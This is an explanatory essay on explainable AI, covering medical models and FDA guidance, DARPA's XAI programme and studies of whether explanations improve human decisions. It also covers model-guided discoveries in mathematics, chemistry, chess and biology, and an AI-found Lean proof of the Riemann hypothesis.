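In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs help. Theories about mechanisms have a poor record by comparison. In the 1980s, for example, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can kill. A trial then found that more patients died with the drugs than without. London concluded that for AI, too, careful testing of how well a system works matters more than whether anyone can explain it.

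This argument is persuasive for a system that has done well in a trial. But the pneumonia researchers were still deciding which model was safe enough to put into one. Their trial would have sent patients home on the model's advice, and the researchers might have discovered the asthma problem through deaths. New drugs go through laboratory and animal tests first. The closest equivalent for a model is to run it on past records, or in the background while doctors decide without it, and this model would have looked good in both tests. Reading the model was the easiest way to find the error, and perhaps the only safe one unless a doctor had guessed it in advance.

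Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that it was a false hope to expect current methods to explain a single decision well enough for a doctor or patient to rely on it. Suppose a heat map highlights part of a lung on an X-ray. The model may have responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would notice, but it may also have used the outline of the heart or the texture of the image in the same area. The map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. A map that highlights the right place therefore makes them more confident, whether or not that assumption is correct. Ghassemi and her colleagues thought that explanations could still help developers look for faults across many cases. They recommended thorough testing to protect patients, including tests on data from other hospitals.

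DeGrave and colleagues had an answer to the last point in a paper from the same year: a shortcut may also work in the new hospital. If two hospitals both use a particular portable machine for their sickest patients, a model that recognises the machine will pass the test in both and fail when one of them buys a new machine. They concluded that explainable AI should be a precondition for using such models on patients. Their results support a weaker requirement, that experts examine the model before a hospital buys it. This is compatible with what Ghassemi and her colleagues say about developers, and it doesn't require showing doctors a heat map at the bedside.

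Supporters of readable models can also reply that the "false hope" criticism is about post-hoc methods. The contributions listed for a patient in a GA²M are the ones used to calculate the prediction, so the explanation is faithful to the model. But doctors may still read "asthma: −0.3" as a fact about asthma rather than about the model.

Specialists still disagree about whether explanations are necessary. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for tissue samples, cites a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. For AI tests that guide cancer treatment, the panel classed good performance and evidence that the performance holds for new patients as essential, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues take the middle position that explanations aren't always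 necessary but contribute a lot to trust, particularly when a tool is new or the stakes are high.

They also ask for two separate checks on a heat map. The first is whether the highlighted area affects the prediction, which one can test by covering it up. The second is whether the area makes sense to a pathologist. A map that highlights the edge of the slide could pass the first check and fail the second, which would be a useful warning. It is more dangerous when a map highlights an area that makes sense to a pathologist but doesn't affect the prediction, because the map looks right.

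Some outputs need less explanation because a doctor can check them directly. If a model outlines every cell it counts as dividing, a pathologist can look at the outlines and recount. Where possible, showing these outlines seems better than giving only a grade for the tumour and explaining it. But nobody can check a prediction such as a patient's chance of dying within a year just by looking.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before they trust an AI tool. They cover the decision the tool is meant to change, the patients in the study, how the researchers defined the predicted outcome, what they compared the model with, how well it performed, the consequences of errors, and who is accountable. None of the questions is about how the model works. Asking how the outcome was defined might still have revealed the asthma problem, because the pneumonia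 models predicted death among patients who got the usual care, while the hospitals wanted to know who would die without it.

### When software escapes the FDA

American law gives developers a reason to let doctors check a model's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

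1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
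4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The first criterion excludes every model that reads X-rays, so such a model remains a device however good its heat maps are. The fourth criterion concerns explanations, but the FDA doesn't require a readable model to meet it, and lists AI among the acceptable methods. It recommends that the developer describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

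A doctor can therefore "review the basis" of an opaque model's advice by reading about how its developers built and tested it. That information is much closer to London's idea of good evidence than to a shape plot. She would learn whether the training data included patients like hers, but probably not that the model subtracts points for asthma.

The FDA takes account of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review the basis for its advice. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study followed bad advice even though they weren't treating an emergency. The criterion depends on whether the software is intended to make that review possible, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can actually do it.

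The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that weren't in the statute. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, thought the 2022 version's disclosure requirements were almost impossible to meet. They read the January changes as requiring less detail. Developers can now summarise their approach at a level that suits the user, and put the most relevant information first.

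The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it treated a score for a particular disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of this but warn that risk scores without proper validation may endanger patients. They might worry about a score like the pneumonia model's, although the FDA could well consider the decision to admit a patient too urgent for the exemption.

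The guidance is not binding, and it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper proposes a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026). A device would first have to do well on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. Expectations would be stricter for devices that act more independently or affect more serious decisions.

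## Why did the US military fund explainable AI, and do explanations improve decisions?

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited researchers to build AI systems that could explain themselves to their users. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two such users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of video, images and text for events of interest. The software raises many false alarms, and she must decide which items to pursue and which to report. The other is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and must decide how to use it on future missions, including some its designers never planned for.

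The analyst judges one recommendation at a time, so a local explanation might be enough. The operator can't approve every move a drone makes in flight and has to learn beforehand where it is reliable. Gunning (2016), in a briefing also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that users would ask a system: why it did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. Only the first two have to be about a single output. Testing a system on many cases would largely answer the next three, as well as much of what clinicians ask about medical AI.

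### Three strategies and eleven teams

DARPA believed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain, a view that Rudin later called a myth. It wanted to improve explanations while keeping accuracy high, and suggested three strategies. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe what the teams did with them:

- **Deep explanation** means changing or extending a neural network so that it produces explanations. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both.
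- **Interpretable models** included rule lists, which Rudin had helped to develop.
- **Model induction** means experimenting with a finished model to build a surrogate, as LIME does. Charles River Analytics systematically included and removed concepts, and built a model of cause and effect from what happened to the output.

Some teams trained a second network to explain the first network's decisions. In an example from Gunning (2017), a progress update with the same title as the briefing, the system identifies a downy woodpecker and mentions the red spot on its crown. The explanation is plausible but not necessarily faithful, because the first network may have relied on the tree trunk instead.

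DARPA expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. It chose 11 teams, so if all the contracts fell within that range, they cost between $35 million and $88 million in total over four years. Charles River Analytics valued its contract at close to $8 million, near the top of the range for four years.

A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included Shane Mueller, who received $808,450 for the work, according to Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). The team first reviewed what researchers already knew. William Clancey, who had tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules almost forty years earlier, helped write the review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019).

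DARPA also required the teams to test their explanations on people. It wanted to know whether users were satisfied, had an accurate mental model of the system (for example, could predict what it would do), did their own task better, and trusted the system when they should. It planned to compare users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none from the same system, and users of a standard opaque system. Comparing the first three groups would show what the explanations contributed, and comparing them with the last would show whether making the system explainable had reduced its accuracy.

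In 2025 a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128, or 0.7%, included a test of an explanation method on people.

### What DARPA learned

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments, 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance on a crowdsourcing website. Turek, who took over the programme from Gunning in 2019, summarises the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and an explanation that took a lot of effort to interpret could make users do worse.

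Some of the techniques made the models themselves more accurate. A method from Berkeley checks whether a classifier's evidence for an answer resembles the evidence it used in training. The method raised accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft. When the programme ended in 2021, its organisers saw results like this as a sign that explainability and accuracy needn't conflict.

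They also concluded that no method suits every user, and that the best teams had combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. The psychologists could describe how explanations work, but the planned computational model for predicting which ones were effective proved too ambitious. The organisers also dropped their plan to test every team on common problems, because they thought trying many different tasks was more valuable. Without common tests, it is hard to say which of the 11 approaches worked best.

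The operator's problem was particularly difficult. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the Charles River project, many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform very well but were too brittle to explain, and users formed "fantastically wrong mental models" that were hard to correct. The team at Oregon State University had more success with a version of the army's after-action review, in which people go through what happened and why. Participants who used it found more of the flaws in an AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who didn't.

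### Why this rather than that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to one another, which Miller thought most AI researchers were unaware of. One of the main findings is that people ask contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. An analyst who asks why the software flagged a lorry may want to know why it flagged that lorry rather than the one behind it, or why it labelled the vehicle a missile launcher rather than a crane. The first answer might be that the lorry had come from a military base, and the second might be the shape of its rear. Miller calls the unspoken alternative, such as the crane, a foil.

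A contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another, is often easier to answer than a plain "why", because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter companion paper, takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

People also expect an explanation to be selective, and rarely want the complete cause of an event. They prefer causes to statistics. "Most vehicles on this road are military" may be good evidence about the lorry, but it doesn't explain anything unless the analyst also learns why military vehicles use the road.

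Even a complete and faithful record of a neural network's calculations would therefore be a poor explanation for the analyst. Counterfactual explanations come closer to what Miller describes, because they answer why a bank refused a loan rather than approved it. In SHAP, the comparison group is the foil.

But Miller's findings are about the explanations people ask for and accept, which may not be the ones that help them make good decisions. A system that presents only two of twenty causes may leave out the one that would have revealed a mistake.

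### Predicting a model without catching its errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help the people who use them. The version published in 2021 covered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The researchers matched the predictions across the groups, so only the presentation differed.

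Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. For example, the model priced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

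This result counts against the view that a readable model lets its users catch errors. It counts less against Caruana's work on pneumonia, where the researchers inspected the model's curves as a separate task before anyone used it on patients. The participants in the apartment study were trying to inspect a model and price a home at the same time.

It also means a team could do well on DARPA's mental-model measure without improving anyone's decisions. In one DARPA project, radiologists who saw example X-rays were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly in 2020 and found that people's success at predicting an AI's answers from its explanations did not indicate how well they would do on real decisions with its help. Their ratings of the explanations did not indicate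 this either.

### People, AI, or both together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their scores. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as people. It correctly judged whether a beer or book review was positive 84% of the time, and correctly answered 65% of questions from a law-school entrance test.

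Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in a review or gave an argument for an answer to the law-school question. People and the AI together sometimes did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also tried explaining the two likeliest answers when the AI was unsure, but that didn't solve the problem.

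In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and whether individuals had high incomes. People tended to be more accurate when they saw an AI's prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made any further difference.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people to a more accurate AI made the results worse. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the results.

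Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles to study the effect of explanations on tasks where people choose between set answers. People did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with an AI that gave just its answer. The comparison between the two kinds of AI covered 7,706 participants, enough to detect a large average effect. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

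### Is checking cheaper than redoing the task?

An average effect close to zero can include some explanations that help and others that do harm. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022) suspected that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of checking it. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI could explain its answer by showing its route.

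In easy mazes, the route made little difference, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route. In hard mazes, the route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking whether it crossed a wall took much less work than searching for the exit. Explanations that were harder to check worked less well. Offering people more money for correct answers also made them rely less on the AI when it was wrong.

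A small calculation shows how the same reasoning could apply to the intelligence analyst. Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of the items it flags, and each false alarm she pursues wastes an hour. Accepting an item without checking it then costs her six minutes on average. She will check it only if that takes less than six minutes, assuming that a check always finds the error:

| What the software gives her | Time to check (minutes) | Expected cost of not checking, as she sees it (minutes) | What she does |
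|---|---|---|---|
| Only its answer | 20 (she has to redo the search) | 6 | Accepts |
| A long technical account | 10 | 6 | Accepts |
| The two seconds of video that it relied on | 2 | 6 | Checks |
| The same video and a persuasive argument | 2 | 1.2 | Accepts |

In the last row, the argument has convinced her that the software is wrong only 2% of the time, so even a two-minute check seems like a waste. This could be what happened in Bansal's experiments. The highlighted words didn't save people much work, because people could read the review themselves, but the highlighting made the AI look more competent.

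Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had worked on Bansal's study, proposed in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They argued that most tasks don't allow this, whatever the explanation method. A list of a defendant's risk factors can't show whether he will reoffend, which is consistent with explanations not helping in Alufaisan's study. The maze is unusual because a complete route proves that the answer is right.

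I think this is the best account of the conflicting results because it explains why DARPA's teams found that explanations helped only on hard tasks, and why effort cancelled the benefit. It also fits the trial in which heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from biased models, since highlighting a bone doesn't help a clinician quickly check for pneumonia. It is consistent with Haag's finding about types of explanation too, because a counterfactual or an example may make checking easy in one task but not in another.

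The account also implies that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A route through the maze is correct or incorrect however the AI found it. Similarly, an analyst who can see the missile launcher for herself doesn't need to know which pixels the software used. Faithfulness still matters when a lender refuses a loan, because the borrower needs the lender's real reasons.

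But the effort of checking an AI's answer isn't the only thing that affects over-reliance. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people worked with an AI, and some had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait for the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did, although it made checking no easier. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

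Some people choose not to see an AI's explanation even when it is free. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which participants decided how to divide a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them. When fairness and financial incentives conflicted, participants avoided information that would have forced them to face the conflict.

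Explanations that make decisions easier to check also do little for DARPA's drone operator, who can't check each decision as the drone makes it. She needs to know in advance when the drone will fail. Test flights and after-action reviews seem more likely to teach her this than an explanation of each manoeuvre.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so on this account their explanations should often make over-reliance worse. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found this in 2025, when 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

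Other participants in Kim's experiment got sources with the answers, and they relied less on the incorrect answers. A link to a source lets people check a fact without researching the question from scratch, but not everyone will check. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online study of AI advice often spent little time on the explanations.

The radiologists may have done best with a language model's step-by-step reasoning because they could check its claims against the scan, which most people can't do. The experiment didn't establish whether this was why they improved, or whether the text described how the model had reached its answer. The second question matters more to AI safety researchers than to a doctor who can look at the scan.

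Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Users can notice a contradiction quickly and without outside knowledge. If developers make explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate, users will lose one of their easiest ways to catch errors.

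## What do scientists want to learn from models that predict well?

Scientists sometimes train a model to predict something they can already measure or calculate. They have little use for the predictions, but a model that predicts well must have found a pattern, and that pattern may reflect a fact about the world that nobody had noticed.

Breiman's warning that conclusions drawn from a model are about the model, not about nature, applies here too. Scientists can conclude that a pattern the model uses exists in nature only if the explanation is faithful to the model, which attribution methods don't guarantee, and the pattern holds outside the training data. The input that the explanation identifies must also affect the outcome itself, rather than just correlate with something else that does.

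Correlated inputs make that last condition hard to meet. Suppose that wheat yields on some farms are 2 tonnes per hectare plus 2 for each unit of rain, and that humidity in the farms' records always equals rain. Three models then fit the records perfectly:

| Model | Share of the credit that goes to rain | Predicted gain from one unit of irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 × rain | All | 2 |
| 2 + rain + humidity | Half | 1 |
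| 2 + 2 × humidity | None | 0 |

A faithful explanation of the third model would lead an agronomist to think that rain doesn't matter. More records from the same farms wouldn't correct this, because humidity would still rise and fall with rain. She would have to water a field without changing the humidity and see what happened. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but when they are close, small chance differences in the data or training can decide which one the model uses.

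### A relation between knots

Mathematicians have a better way to check a pattern, which is to prove it. To them a knot is a closed loop in space, and they tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others measure the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between the two kinds:

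1. They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, against a baseline of 25%, so there was probably some relationship to find.
2. They measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, by averaging the size of the gradient over the whole dataset. Three measurements of the cusp, the region closest to the knot, stood out.
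3. They trained another network on those three measurements alone. It did as well as the original, which confirmed the attribution without relying on gradients.
4. The mathematicians in the team combined the three into one new quantity, the natural slope. It is the real part of λ/μ, where λ and μ describe two ways of travelling around the edge of the cusp. A straight line fitted to the slope alone also predicted 78% of signatures, and the signature was roughly half the slope.

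They then conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot (the kind that has this geometry)

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × vol + c₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had built from braids for the purpose. What they eventually proved was

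|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here inj is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space has a very narrow part. Halving it makes the bound eight times looser, but it is rarely very small in practice. The injectivity radius was also one of the next inputs on the attribution list. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the full proof.

A biologist with millions of examples and no exceptions would probably have published the first version. Davies and colleagues warn that what a network reveals holds only for the kind of examples it was trained on, and here random sampling didn't produce the kind that were exceptions.

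*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review, points out that machine learning contributed only the finding that three parameters largely predict the signature. People chose the inputs, invented the slope and proved the theorem. It also questions whether deep learning usually beats simpler statistics on this kind of problem. Both points are fair. A patient statistician might have found the slope, since there were only a dozen inputs and the relationship was nearly linear, although nobody had done so in this much-studied field.

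The team's other project, on the mathematics of symmetry, is harder to dismiss in this way. Its inputs were graphs with up to about 360,000 nodes, too large for anyone to inspect. Attribution showed that edges of a certain type were unusually common in the parts of the graphs that influenced the network's predictions, although the network had not been given the edges' labels. This finding led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph in two, and they proved that the quantity they wanted could be calculated from the two pieces.

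### A class of antibiotics

Chemists can confirm a prediction only by experiment. Felix Wong, Erica Zheng and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the Broad Institute, tested about 39,000 compounds to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections (*Nature*, 2024). They then trained neural networks that take a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds to predict whether it would stop the bacteria's growth. They trained other networks to predict whether a compound would poison human cells, and ran the networks on some 12 million compounds.

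A list of high-scoring compounds is useful, but chemists prefer to find a class of compounds with a common core, because they can vary the rest of the molecule to make a better drug. The researchers therefore searched each promising compound for its "rationale", a small connected piece that still got a high score from the network. The search starts with the whole molecule and removes atoms and bonds from the outside. There are too many possible cuts to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its time on the cuts that have worked best so far. If several compounds from the list share a rationale that no known antibiotic contains, they may form a new class.

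The team bought and tested 283 compounds. Two with the same rationale worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and each cut the number of bacteria in infected mice about tenfold.

That result is stronger evidence for the prediction than for the explanation. The network would have ranked the two compounds highly even without a search for rationales, and the shared piece might only accompany whatever kills the bacteria, as humidity accompanied rain. A chemist can test the explanation by making versions of the molecule with and without the piece.

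The rationale also does not explain how the drug works, which took further laboratory experiments to find out. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong cites "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy, without doing much damage to human cell membranes. Halicin, which the same laboratory discovered in 2020, appears to work similarly but on a different group of bacteria.

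### Teaching grandmasters

Scientists already had names for the parts of knots and molecules, so they could use those names in explanations. A model may also have learned something people have no word for. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good place to look for such concepts because it plays better than any human and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be read from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans lack.

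They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations, so the researchers took the line it preferred and lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The vector z⁺ lists the network's activations for the preferred line, and z⁻ lists those for a rejected one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, makes most of those entries zero. For concepts about something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

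This produces many candidate concepts. To see which were useful, the researchers tried using example positions to teach each one to an early version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it. This eliminated 97.6% of them. The researchers also required that a concept be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

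Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
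| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

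The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it appears.

The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned that strange moves work in these puzzles, although they think players at this level always look for such moves. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to settle this. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

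The researchers also can't say exactly what the concepts are. They describe one as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies. If the grandmasters did learn this concept, they learned it from examples.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from its deeper layers. This fits the idea that strong play depends on concepts people don't have, though the deeper layers may also hold familiar concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

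### Genomes, proteins and blood tests

Biologists have since tried similar methods on models of DNA and proteins, often with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features. So far the features have mostly matched what biologists already knew.

- **Proteins:** In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou published an analysis of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. One feature responded to a known pattern called the Nudix box, including in a protein whose database entry didn't mention it. A second database did list it, so the model had exposed a gap in the records. This was a check against existing data and not an experiment.
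- **Genomes:** Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has features that mark where the coding parts of genes begin and end. They also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth.
- **Leukaemia:** Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, predicts how changes to DNA affect the activity of genes. Its developers used it to study mutations that switch on a cancer gene, TAL1, and traced the effect to a new docking site for a protein called MYB. Laboratory experiments had established this mechanism in 2014.
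- **Alzheimer's disease:** In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that a model that detected the disease from DNA fragments in blood relied largely on the fragments' lengths. A simple classifier based on length also worked on a separate group of patients.

The Alzheimer's result is the only one of these that would be new to medicine, and it has the least experimental support. How a clinic stores and processes blood can change fragment lengths, so the same pattern could appear if patients' samples were handled differently from those of healthy volunteers. The second group of patients makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

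Experiments have confirmed some new predictions made by models. In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported that a model of cells had identified silmitasertib as a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system under certain conditions, and tests on human cells supported the prediction. But the researchers obtained it by querying the model, without working out what the model had learned.

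### Proofs that nobody understands

In mathematics, models can now supply the proof as well as the pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

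The Lean community certified the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, using checks that don't require anyone to follow the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four: that the theorem written in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it ends in a proof of this theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) adds that the checkers used several independent programs.

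Alpöge released no paper. He first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put it at about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Reading that many at 50 pages a day would take over three years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

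De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so Alpöge's doesn't count as one. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so Alpöge's is more certain than most of what mathematicians publish. I think it is better to call it a proof and say what it lacks. Mathematicians can already rely on the many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", but they can't yet try the ideas behind the proof on other problems, which is often the main reward for solving a famous one.

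Terence Tao had argued a few months earlier that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) says that mathematicians have always both produced results and studied them, and that AI is separating the two jobs. Mathematicians would then study a machine's output much as the chess researchers studied AlphaZero's, with the advantage of knowing that it is correct.

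STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has already made authors' understanding a condition of publication. Its programme committee set out the new rules for 2027 in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The committee worries that AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and that these authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference. It also predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the last two conferences. STOC has since listed 1,665.

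Each author may appear on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so that people have to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with a human author visible on screen, and allow reviewers to reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

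An author with a proof like Alpöge's would struggle to make such a video. But someone could rehearse a talk that an AI system helped prepare, and viewers can't question the speaker in a recording. Reviewers also don't have to watch the video.

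## Why do AI safety researchers want to read a model's internals?

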